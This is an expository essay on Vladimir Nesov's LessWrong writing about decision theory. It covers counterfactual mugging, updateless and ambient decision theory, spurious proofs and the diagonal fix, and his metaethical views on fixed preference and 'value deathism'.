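# Vladimir Nesov's LessWrong writing on decision theory, metaethics and compute scaling

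## The counterfactual mugging problem

Vladimir Nesov has posted since 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The forum grew up around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after its 2012 summit, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In an early comment, Nesov wrote that he began to think seriously about rationality only after he had started to think about AI. Much of his work is in comment threads and short posts. It covers decision theory (how an agent should choose), metaethics (what it means to have values at all) and, in the 2020s, the amount of computation used to train large AI models. His comments from around the start of 2025 include both estimates of GPT-4's training compute and remarks on decision theory.

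### Newcomb's problem and three ways to decide

Decision theory studies which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Much of the argument about it on LessWrong starts from Newcomb's problem. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict people's decisions, puts two boxes in front of you. You may take both boxes or only the second. The first holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in the second only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

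An agent following causal decision theory compares what each act would bring about. The second box is already full or empty, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. The agent therefore takes both, but Omega foresaw this and left the second box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000. An agent following evidential decision theory asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had performed each act. Learning that it had taken only the second box would be very good news, because agents who do so get $1 million, so it takes one box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, sided with the one-boxers in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, where his slogan was "Rational agents should WIN". He thought that if a way of reasoning predictably leaves people poorer, something is wrong with the reasoning.

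Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on the forum in 2009, an agent chooses a policy, meaning a complete list of what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best before any observation comes in, then does what that policy prescribes for what it actually observes. It keeps weighing every branch at its original odds, including branches that most agents would disregard once their observations ruled them out. Evidential and updateless agents both take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they choose differently in Nesov's problem.

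### The post of March 2009

Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging* on 19 March 2009. In its thought experiment, Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and asks you for $100 because the coin came up tails. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You know that Omega is truthful and predicts correctly. Your choice now has no other consequences.

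From before the toss, a person who pays on tails can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a person who refuses can expect $0. After the toss the sum changes. You have learned that the coin landed tails, and updating on that moves the probability of tails from 0.5 to 1. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. The causal agent refuses, since paying brings about nothing except the loss. The evidential agent refuses as well: it already knows how the coin landed, so its own payment is no longer good news about anything. The updateless agent, still at even odds, pays. The forum's wiki page on *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the same three verdicts.

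Nesov ruled out several easy reasons to pay. With advance notice, you could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you kept the $100, which would make paying easy, but you hear of the game only after the toss. A postscript adds two more conditions. The coin is deterministic, so it lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some world. You therefore can't justify paying by appealing to a real twin elsewhere who collects the $10,000. The deal is also unique and Omega will never return, so paying can't improve your reputation or get you better terms next time. Nesov then asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning, which turned Yudkowsky's slogan against the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky had used it to support.

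A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* points to an earlier problem with a similar structure. It comes from Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported it in 2007. Von Korff's rule was to plan all one's future decisions so as to maximise expected utility now, and then stick to the plan. In his story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god gives him a gold coin only if he would have given a beggar a penny. This is Nesov's problem except that the meetings recur, so generous travellers visibly prosper and the case is much less puzzling. Nesov had been arguing for some months before UDT appeared that decisions should be made without updating, and Wei Dai credited him with both the mugging problem and its no-update solution.

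### Whether to pay

The argument for paying starts from the kind of agent you would want to be. Suppose the coin had landed heads, and Omega told you it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that you would refuse to pay. You would wish you were someone who pays. According to the wiki page, people generally agree that anyone who can commit to paying in advance should do so. One commenter under Nesov's post argued that if you want to be someone who does X when Y happens, you have to do X when Y happens. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so the even chance of $10,000 is gone. That is true, and those who favor paying accept it. The two sides disagree about whether to base the choice on the odds before the toss or the odds you hold now.

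A more formal argument concerns agents that can rewrite themselves. A commenter on Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) imagined an agent that is offered the chance today to turn itself into a payer before a mugging tomorrow. By ordinary expected utility, it should accept, so an agent that refuses muggings would change itself into one that pays as soon as it expected a mugging. The forum says such an agent lacks reflective consistency, meaning that it would not choose to keep its own way of choosing. This seems a good reason not to build such an agent, but a weaker reason to pay for a person who got no such offer and has already seen the coin land tails.

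Chris Leong and a forum member who writes as Cousin_it independently found a symmetric version. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. Whichever way the coin lands, a refuser gets nothing and a payer nets $9,900. The $10,000 depends only on what you would have done on the other result, so an agent that disregards branches it knows to be unreal will refuse both times and is certain to end up poorer than a payer. Always ignoring what one would have done on the other result therefore cannot be right, at least for an agent that wants money. But this conclusion does not carry straight over to Nesov's original problem, where a refuser who sees tails ends up $100 richer than a payer who sees tails.

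A side bet placed before the toss closes that gap. If a payer stakes $5,050 on tails at even odds, it ends up with $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 on heads and $5,050 − $100 = $4,950 on tails. Either way, it finishes $4,950 ahead of a refuser who did not bet. But the agent has to know about the game beforehand to place the bet, and in that case it could simply have committed itself to paying.

However, the loss is certain, and the gain belongs to a branch that does not exist. Intuitions in favour of paying may also depend on features that Nesov removed from the problem. In another comment, a friend named Bob buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery for $100 while you are out. The ticket loses, and Bob would like his $100 back. Most people would pay him, but they expect to keep dealing with him, and his purchase never depended on a prediction that they would repay a loss. Yudkowsky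 argued that most people say yes to Omega once they picture it as a regular part of the environment that often makes such offers. He is probably right, which suggests that people agree because they imagine the offer being repeated.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made the wider complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under the theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the blackmail is already happening, so avoiding it is not an option. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. His better point is that whether such agents do better depends on how one counts. In counterfactual mugging, refusers are $100 ahead among people who have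 seen tails, but payers are $4,950 ahead when averaged over both results. An environment could also always contain someone who punishes agents for following a particular theory.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) compares decision theories by the expected utility of an agent that follows each one. It assumes that the agents' models of their situation are correct and that a theory affects its followers' fortunes only through the acts it implies. Under these assumptions, causal decision theory does better than evidential decision theory, and a third theory, called PDT, does best. Omega's payment after heads seems to violate the second assumption, because it rewards a disposition on which the agent never acts. If so, the theorem does not apply to counterfactual mugging.

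*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the decision theory developed on LessWrong "commitment theory" and denies that it competes with causal or evidential theory. Commitment theory tells you which commitments to make, while the other two tell you which act to perform. This fits the agreement about advance commitment rather well, but it does not answer Nesov's question of what someone who made no commitment should do.

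In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski calls a problem all-upside when reasoning from an earlier standpoint benefits the very agent who does it, in the situation it is in. The wiki page places Newcomb's problem in this category. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, because the gain goes to another possible self that the deciding agent no longer believes exists, and whether the trade is good depends on the probabilities the agent started with. So a person can take one box in Newcomb's problem and still refuse to give Omega the $100 without obvious inconsistency.

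Mixed-upside cases can also arise in more ordinary settings. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a card game that they treat as equivalent to Nesov's problem. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may reveal it. Bob, who knows exactly how Alice reasons, then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she reveals low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer from her silence that a card is high, which costs her $1, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never reveals, Bob's probability stays at one half and she loses 25 cents each time. To get the smaller average loss, Alice must accept a 25-cent loss on a low card that she could avoid by revealing it, so that Bob learns nothing from her silence when the card is high. People do something similar when they decline to answer an innocent question so that they can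 also decline a guilty one.

### No-mega, who pays the refusers

A commenter, Caspian, raised a different objection under *Counterfactual Mugging*. Suppose a second being, No-mega, is as trustworthy as Omega but asks you for nothing. It predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for the $100, and gives you $10,000 only if you would have refused. Being willing to pay Omega can now lose you $10,000, so Caspian asked what you should commit to if you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*.

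The payer expects 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and the refuser expects 10,000*p*. Paying is the better policy when

4,950(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*,

that is, when *p* is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. (A forum comment that works the sum reaches 9/29, about 0.31, because it sets Omega's request at a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.)

Nesov replied that one commits to giving the $100 only "in exactly the situation I described", not to anyone who asks. Better still, one works out each decision on the spot in a reflectively consistent way. This answers the worry that any stranger with a story could exploit people who would pay. It does not fully answer the problem of No-mega, who rewards or punishes the same part of the agent's policy, which is what to do on meeting Omega after tails. To set No-mega aside, one has to think it improbable, or think that a third being with the opposite preference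 is about as likely and cancels it out. Both views are reasonable, but they are judgements about prior probabilities, so an updateless agent's answer is only as good as its prior, which it does not revise.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a July 2009 post by forum member MBlume, asks which prior you should use when deciding whether to pay Omega. With a fair coin, the answer is easy: one half. MBlume replaces the coin with a marble in an urn, which is either red or blue. You have studied its colour for years, and your estimate has gone up and down. Omega looks, finds that the marble is blue and asks you to pay. You are supposed to reason from the odds you gave before you knew the colour, but you gave different odds at different times.

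### A digit of pi in place of the coin

On 5 September 2009, Nesov posted a harder version of the problem, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, in which Omega uses the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin toss. Omega finds that the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because it is even. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have given it $100 for an even one. A coin could have landed the other way, but a world in which this digit is odd is a contradiction. Nesov wanted to show that this difference matters less than it seems to, because an agent that has not computed the digit can plan for both cases just as it plans for both sides of a coin.

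Nesov's explanation treats the agent as a program. Take the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5, so Omega must decide whether to pay. Suppose the agent's program computes the digit and gives $100 only if it is odd. The unaltered program would give the money, but Omega needs to know what the agent would do if the digit were even. Omega therefore performs surgery on the program, replacing the step that tests whether the digit is odd with "false", and runs the altered version. This version doesn't give the $100, so the agent gets no $10,000. With the coin, Omega likewise replaces "heads" with "tails" in the agent's knowledge.

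It is hard to decide what to change in the counterfactual, because a coin's result enters the agent's mind at one identifiable point, as an observation, while a mathematical fact may enter anywhere, perhaps in a form nobody would recognise. One commenter asked what happens if Omega uses the number 0 in place of the digit, and how anyone would compute a world in which 0 is odd. The commenter concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the digit were even, only whatever Omega's program produces. (If Omega merely *told* you that the digit was even, there would be an objective answer, since it could run your program on that input.) Nesov thought the two cases differed in degree. Hardly anything else an agent knows depends on the 10,000th digit of pi, so it can be isolated, whereas everything depends on whether numbers like 1 are even. He was less sure whether a human should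 pay, and wrote that he had changed his mind more than once. He first followed UDT, then suspected that the human brain simply stops caring about a branch when it learns that the branch is unreal.

Schwarz's critique also applies here. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement, so if "the digit is odd" is false, it implies both that Omega pays and that it does not. Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing the impossible, and the surgery is at best the beginning of one. In the next few years Nesov and others turned to agents that reason by proof, partly to handle such suppositions more rigorously.

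Even with a workable model, choosing the prior is still a problem, and a worse one than before. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an AI that cannot compute a distant digit of pi but must write a second program, with ample computing power, to face the mugging on its behalf. The second program matters only for whether it pays, so writing it amounts to accepting or declining a bet on the digit at 100 to 1. The AI should accept, but then the second program has to pay even after the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. An agent should be ignorant enough of mathematics to pay Omega and informed enough to understand the game, and Demski could find no natural line between the two. Another difficulty is that an agent too weak to compute the digit will usually be too weak to prove that the digit is hard to compute.

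This issue is still debated. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) treats it as a trade-off in mathematical as well as empirical questions, because an agent that fixes its policy early gives up the use of what it learns later. Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise updatelessness in this picture of an agent afraid of information. As he understands it, an updateless agent can learn freely, because learning does not break its coordination with the selves it might have been. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to the argument from self-modification and asked under what conditions an agent keeps its properties over time. Earlier work had required agents to prove that their actions met some criterion, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are sound. Demski and colleagues let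 their agents maximise expected utility instead, and sketched basic positive results for several versions of UDT.

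## How a decision can control a program with no inputs

An agent that is a deterministic program will only do one thing. When it works out what would happen if it did something else, it is reasoning about something impossible, like a world in which an even digit of pi is odd. In 2009 Nesov had handled the pi case by letting Omega edit the agent's program. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, posted on 5 September 2010, he argued that an agent can weigh its options without anyone editing its program.

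### Newcomb's problem with nothing to vary

Someone who wants to control a system usually has a formula linking the outcome to a setting they can adjust, and looks for the best setting. Nesov's example has no such setting. It is Newcomb's problem, written as a program by Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on the forum as Cousin_it. An equivalent version is:

```
world():
    second_box = 1000000 if agent() is 1, otherwise 0
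    extra      = 1000    if agent() is 2, otherwise 0
    return second_box + extra
```

The program agent() returns 1 to take only the second box and 2 to take both. The first line stands for the prediction and the next for the agent's actual choice.

Like world(), agent() has no inputs, so you could paste its code into both places where world() calls it and get one longer program with nothing left to adjust. This makes agent() a part of world() rather than an input to it. Nesov calls the result a constant program. Its code alone determines its output, which is the same every time it runs. The agent's task is to make that output as large as possible.

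In a second program, world2(), the first line instead calls agent2(), the predictor's model of the agent. This model always returns the same answer as agent(), but its code may look completely different. If the agent tried to find its influence by searching world2() for its own code, it would find only the call that decides the extra $1,000. It would treat the contents of the second box as settled, take both boxes and get $1,000. One commenter proposed trying out each answer in turn where agent() appears, which fails for the same reason.

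A third program, world3(), takes the agent's choice as an explicit input, while agent2() still fills the box. Nesov thought this input did more harm than good, because it draws attention to only one of two equally important dependencies. He advised plugging the choice into the program, forgetting where it went, and working out from scratch everything that depends on the decision.

### Acting on a proof

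Nesov argues that an agent can influence an output that is already fixed because it usually doesn't know what that output is. It can prove some facts about world2(), but normally not what the program returns or what the agent itself decides. However, it can make a statement such as "agent() = 1" true by returning 1, and whatever follows from that statement is then true as well.

Slepnev had turned this into an algorithm a few weeks earlier, in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*. The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". When the search ends, it takes the statement with the largest U and returns the matching A. For world2(), it can prove

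[agent() = 1 ⇒ world2() = 1000000] and [agent() = 2 ⇒ world2() = 1000].

Both proofs need only the code of world2() and the fact that agent2() always agrees with agent(). The agent compares the two sums and returns 1. Nesov calls the pair a moral argument, meaning a proved statement that links each possible action to an outcome and that the agent then acts on.

One of the two implications is always vacuously true. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true. Since the agent returns 1, "agent() = 2" is false, so the second implication would be true with any sum in it. By returning 1, the agent makes the first implication's condition true and so determines that world2() returns $1,000,000.

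Although anything follows from a falsehood, the agent never proves two different payoffs for one action, as long as its proof system proves only truths and its search is long enough to include the steps below. Suppose it proved that taking both boxes yields $1,000 and also that it yields $2,000. Together these imply that the agent does not take both, from which it could prove that taking both yields a trillion dollars. That would be the largest sum on offer, so the agent would take both boxes, contradicting what it had proved. The option it is going to reject therefore looks like a coherent world in which it gets $1,000, although no such world is possible. The agent cannot make this argument itself, because it would have to prove that its own proof system is consistent.

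Nesov concluded that a decision problem doesn't need to specify counterfactuals. Given a description of the actual environment and a way to value it, the agent derives the alternative worlds through its proofs. This partly answers Schwarz, who knew of no good model for supposing the impossible, because the agent only proves implications and never has to suppose that it does what it doesn't do.

The answer covers only an agent's own options. Slepnev warned that the method fails badly when one agent applies it to another. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example in which a program always chooses Low, although High, Medium and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. An outside reasoner can easily prove that the program never chooses Medium. The reasoner can then also prove that choosing Medium would yield 3, or any other number, so it may rate Medium as the program's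 best choice. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that logical implication is the right way to formalise "what would happen if".

### Ambient control and its sources

Nesov named this kind of influence ambient control because the agent does not exert it from any particular place. The agent controls anything whose behaviour follows from its decision, wherever that thing is. The name predates his September post, since Slepnev had described his own algorithm in August as building on Nesov's ambient control, which built on Wei Dai's UDT, which built on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

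Nesov gave a similar account of who did what. Yudkowsky suggested that a decision could control the environment at more points than the agent's actual location, which left open how to find those points. In Dai's UDT the agent infers them for itself, but Dai left the inference to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev supplied a working algorithm, first for the Prisoner's Dilemma and then in a more general form. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Nesov contributed the analysis of constant programs and the name. The forum's entry on *Ambient Decision Theory*, by Nesov and others, describes it as a variant of UDT that replaces Dai's module with first-order logic.

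Nesov once thought UDT applied only when someone told the agent where it appeared, which Dai's examples mark with a symbol S. Dai explained that S stood for the agent's full source code, and that he had always meant the agent to take into account copies and predictions of itself without being shown them. Nesov accepted this and wrote that UDT had been ambient control all along, stated slightly less formally.

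Soares and Fallenstein split UDT into two ideas. The first is to choose a whole policy instead of a single act, which the philosopher David Gauthier had advocated in 1994. The second is to treat a decision as the output of an algorithm that may be running in several places, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn reached independently. Their "retro blackmail" case needs both ideas. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code, and a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. A proof-based agent starts from the best outcome, losing nothing, and looks for a policy that provably leads to it. If its policy were to pay, the researcher would foresee this and release the virus, so the agent refuses and the blackmail never happens. A causal agent would pay,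 because it would assume that it can't influence the researcher's old copy of its code.

### Proofs that make themselves true

In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov examined a serious flaw in the procedure. Write A for the agent's action and U for the payoff. Suppose that the first two statements the agent proves in Newcomb's problem are

[A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 1000].

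If it acts on them, it takes both boxes. A = 1 is then false, which makes the first statement true. The agent has made no logical mistake, but it gets $999,000 less than it could have. A spurious proof of this kind is valid only because the agent never takes the action the proof is about. An agent therefore needs a proof system that yields only truths, and it also has to find the useful truths before the spurious ones.

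A commenter under Slepnev's 2010 post had noticed the same thing with probabilities. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An "evil" source of probabilities could assign 99% to each of two statements: if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1, and if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5. The agent would choose action 2, and both statements would turn out to be true.

Slepnev built an explicit case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, sixteen days after Nesov's post. He credited Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem, and Nesov was one of two people who had asked for a formal version. Action 1 pays $5 and anything else pays $10. The agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and follows its recommendation if it is valid. Let X be the statement "action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays at most 5", read as a pair of implications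 like those above. The other program searches for a proof of X and gives the agent any it finds. If X has a proof, the agent receives it and takes action 1, which makes X true. This reasoning can be carried out in the proof system, so the system proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it then also proves X, so the agent takes action 1 and gets $5 instead of $10.

Slepnev designed his proof-supplying program to be malicious, but he showed that a similar problem could arise by accident. If the $10 payoff takes a long time to compute, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length. An agent that tries short proofs first could then find the spurious proof before the genuine one.

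### The diagonal step

Nesov's repair borrows from the proof that no program can predict for every program whether it will halt. If such a predictor existed, you could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. An agent can use the same trick on its own reasoning. If it ever proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Assuming that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, having this rule in the agent's code is enough to rule out such proofs, so the rule is never triggered.

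The simplest version needs an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether a statement has a proof. Slepnev set it out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* in December 2011, crediting the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent first checks whether a formal system proves that it won't take some action, and if so takes that action. Otherwise it finds a provable payoff for each action and chooses the best. In Newcomb's problem, the system can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000. If it also proved that taking one box yields $42, it would have proved that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box, which would make the system unsound. A sound system therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent takes one box.

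No real computer has such an oracle, so in 2012 Nesov described a finite version:

1. Find proofs of the two correct statements that don't depend on how the agent works. Let L be the greatest length they need.
2. Have the agent go through proofs in order of length. It will then have found both correct statements by the time it has covered length L.
3. Before it acts on anything, have it check all proofs up to a little more than 2L. If one of them shows that it won't take some action, it takes that action.

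Suppose there were a spurious proof of [A = 1 ⇒ U = 0] no longer than L. There is also a correct proof of [A = 1 ⇒ U = 1000000] within that length. Joining the two proofs and adding a few lines to show that the payoff can't be both gives a proof that A is not 1. This proof is at most slightly longer than 2L, so the check in step 3 finds it and the agent takes action 1. The system would then have proved a false statement, which would make it unsound. So if the system is sound, no spurious proof can turn up before the correct ones, and the agent takes one box.

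The argument requires a sound proof system and a known L. A commenter, endoself, pointed out that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so extending it might lengthen proofs about the agent and raise L. Nesov agreed that this could happen. In his example L does not depend on the check, but in general one needs an L that remains an upper bound after the check is extended. The dependence seems harmless in world(), where the proofs can ignore the agent's code. It matters more in world2() if the agent has to prove for itself that agent2() matches agent(), because that proof may have to go through the agent's code line by line.

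The oracle version avoids having to choose a limit. Slepnev had complained that the limit in his earlier algorithm was a "magic constant", which nobody could derive from the world program alone. Nesov's L is less arbitrary, but choosing it still requires knowing roughly what the right proofs look like before the agent starts.

### A strong agent and a weak predictor

An agent should not make everything about itself unpredictable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can cooperate if each can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's. Nesov noted that the diagonal step allows this, because it blocks short proofs of "I cooperate" but not of "if I cooperate, the other does too".

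The hardest case for him was one Gary Drescher had raised, which the forum calls "agent simulates predictor". In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent and relies on a general understanding of how the agent reasons. The agent simulates the predictor in full, learns what it will do, and sees that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction is. The predictor can follow this reasoning without any simulation, so it leaves the second box empty. The agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000 because it had enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

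Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler game from Slepnev that has the same moral. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number they wrote in dollars if the two numbers sum to 10 or less. A person who knows only that their opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The opponent foresees this and writes 1.

Nesov's diagnosis was that an agent needs more than one hypothetical outcome to compare, and here the simulation gives it the same prediction for both of its actions. He proposed a change on each side:

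- The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it fails. When it predicts one box, it is therefore right.
- The agent runs its own reasoning for a limited number of steps. If it derives within those steps that the predictor has predicted one box, it takes both.

The second rule would falsify a prediction that the first rule guarantees, so a sound agent can't derive the prediction within the limit. It may still be able to derive that the predictor will predict one box *if* the agent takes one box, which is what it needs to choose well.

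Dai wrote that if the predictor does predict one box, the agent can prove it by simulating the predictor, and he couldn't see how the diagonal step would prevent this. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it has run enough steps to complete the simulation. The period guarded by the diagonal step is tiny compared with what the agent could compute. This seems a fair reply, but it means the agent does well by acting before it has used its ability to simulate the predictor.

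Dai's other objection was that an agent has no obvious way to tell which parts of the world are "opponents" that it should make unpredictable. He called this a potentially show-stopping problem. Nesov answered that he had not proposed a complete algorithm, and suggested that the agent might make all sorts of facts unpredictable, provided it could still predict them conditionally on its own decision. He thought that being able to predict an event only given your own decision might even be what it means to gain control over it. This definition doesn't tell the agent how to make facts unpredictable in this way, and Nesov listed that among the open problems, along with a formal proof that both sides choose one box.

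The outcome also depends on which side has reason to trust the other's proofs. In one formal model, the agent reasons in a system strong enough to prove that the predictor's system is sound, and it takes one box. If the two swap systems, the agent takes both boxes. This is arguably reasonable, since the agent then has no assurance that the predictor reasons soundly.

### What later work kept

Research on cooperation between programs kept the proof search but dropped the comparison of payoffs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, a proof of cooperation would make it cooperate, so the proof system proves "if cooperation is provable, then FairBot cooperates". By Löb's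 theorem, FairBot cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit Slepnev with the first proof of this. The reasoning has the same form as the spurious proof that cost his other agent $5, but here both players benefit.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, whereas earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies. Those programs had the same limitation as an agent that searches world2() for its own code. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that such a program defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an added comment. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same approach to derive FairBot's cooperation.

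Demski and colleagues dropped proofs in favour of expected utility, which their agents calculate for each option by assuming they take it. One version, UDT 1.1, picks its whole policy at once. They showed that it never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on how it behaves. An older version, UDT 1.0, picks one response at a time and can settle on a worse outcome. Suppose an agent is asked twice to press a green or a red button, with its memory of the first press erased. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. For UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues therefore had to add assumptions that rule out such cases.

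These agents don't need a diagonal step to guard against spurious proofs, but they still can't know their own decision in advance. Once an agent is certain it won't take an action, the assumption that it does has probability zero, so the action's expected utility is undefined. Choosing a prior over mathematical facts also remains difficult. In the framework that Demski and colleagues start from, an agent's early beliefs about mathematics can be almost anything, so a policy based on those beliefs would be largely arbitrary.

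## Preference, changing values and metaethics

Metaethics is the study of what moral words such as "right" mean, whether moral claims can be true or false, and how anyone could find out. The question of which acts are right belongs to ordinary ethics.

The agents in the previous section tried to maximise a payoff that someone had already written into the world program. In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, posted in October 2010, Nesov asked what it would mean for such an agent to have values. He gave a formal answer, but within a few months he decided that no formal definition could capture everything a person cares about. He never set out his metaethics in full. Most of it is scattered through replies to other people, and he called one of the longest replies "very sketchy".

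### Values as axioms

Nesov's agent reasons in a mathematical theory such as Peano arithmetic. He adds two symbols to the theory, A for the agent's actual action and U for the utility that actually results. One set of axioms defines A using the agent's program. Another set defines U, and Nesov calls this set the agent's preference. U is a single fixed value, and its definition need not mention the agent, list options or score possible worlds.

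For example, suppose U is the number of lamps lit in a building. The axioms describe a controller that runs some program B, lights three lamps if B returns 1 and lights five if B returns 2. They don't mention the agent, which can also return 1 or 2. But if the agent can prove that B always gives the same answer as its own program, it can also prove

[A = 1 ⇒ U = 3] and [A = 2 ⇒ U = 5].

It returns 2, and five lamps are lit.

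Decision theorists usually start with a set of possible worlds and a utility function that scores them, but Nesov derives both from what the agent can prove. The possible worlds are the outcomes that appear in the statements the agent proves, which in the example are three lamps or five lamps. A utility function is any function F for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can also work out F's value for each possible action, such as F(A) = 2A + 1 in the example. The second condition rules out a function that equals U whatever the action, which would be correct but useless to an agent that doesn't know U.

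There is only one such function over the agent's possible actions. If there were two different ones, the agent could prove two different payoffs for the same action, which the safeguards in the previous section are meant to prevent.

Once the agent has proved that U = 2A + 1, it can forget about the controller and the lamps, because this formula and the definition of A together give U the same value as its original definition. For Nesov, making a decision is mostly a matter of deriving, from the original definition of U, one that shows how U depends on the action. The original definition could describe an infinite mathematical structure rather than a program, so in principle an agent could care about, and have ambient control over, things that are not physical processes.

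All of this takes the axioms as given. It explains what values could be for an agent that acts on proofs, but not how to write down the axioms for a human being.

### Why preference would not change

If an agent's preference is the definition of a constant, new evidence can't change it. An agent that discovers that B matches its own program learns how to get more lamps lit, but it still wants the same thing. Nesov insisted on this in comments, writing that the task is to work out what a fixed preference implies, and that modifying the preference is "exactly the wrong way" to proceed. He compared preference to a program's source code, which completely determines whether the program will ever halt. Running the program doesn't change the code, and may never show whether it halts, however long it runs.

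Wei Dai pointed out that people's preferences, by contrast, are vague and that arguments change them. He asked whether people should therefore stop listening to arguments and fill in the vague parts at random, which he thought made little sense. Under Nesov's view, people can keep listening, because an argument can help them compute something they were already interested in, as a proof does. Another commenter added that a person's preferences are not separate from the rest of the mind, so hunger or tiredness can affect the outcome of a philosophical discussion. Nesov replied that he would leave the conversation until the commenter took seriously the claim that preference is not to be modified.

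This did not settle whether people have a fixed preference to discover, as Nesov's definition assumes. Suppose someone would reach different moral views depending on the order in which they heard the same arguments, and each view would seem to them an improvement. Then either one order would mislead them, or there is no fixed answer to find.

We also can't infer people's values from their behaviour. In another comment, Nesov rejected the claim that people who respond to a hospital's prestige, and ignore information about its quality, must really care about prestige. He argued that human behaviour doesn't closely follow any coherent goals. People may have such goals, he wrote, but the goals are too loosely connected to what people do to be apparent. This is a good reason not to equate values with behaviour, but it also means that behaviour provides little evidence that the coherent goals exist.

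### Value deathism

Also in October 2010, Nesov posted *Value Deathism*, a short reply to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson. Goertzel had written that human values have always evolved and will keep evolving alongside AI. Hanson thought it "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

Nesov's argument goes roughly like this:

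1. Future agents will shape the world according to their own values.
2. If those values differ from ours, the world will be less good by our values than it could have been.
3. This is equally true of sudden and gradual change, although gradual change is easier to accept.
4. The change may be impossible to prevent, but that has no bearing on whether it is bad.

The title comes from a comparison with death. People who believe death is unavoidable often persuade themselves that it is desirable or isn't real. Nesov thought Goertzel and Hanson were doing the same with the loss of the future.

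One commenter answered that feasibility does matter, and that someone whose ultimate goal is to square the circle should give it up, and even stop wanting it, on learning that it is impossible. That is good advice about what to attempt, but people don't usually think a fatal illness stops being bad once it becomes incurable, so Nesov's fourth step seems right. But Hanson already concedes some loss when he writes "if not ideal", and he and Nesov may disagree mainly about how large it is.

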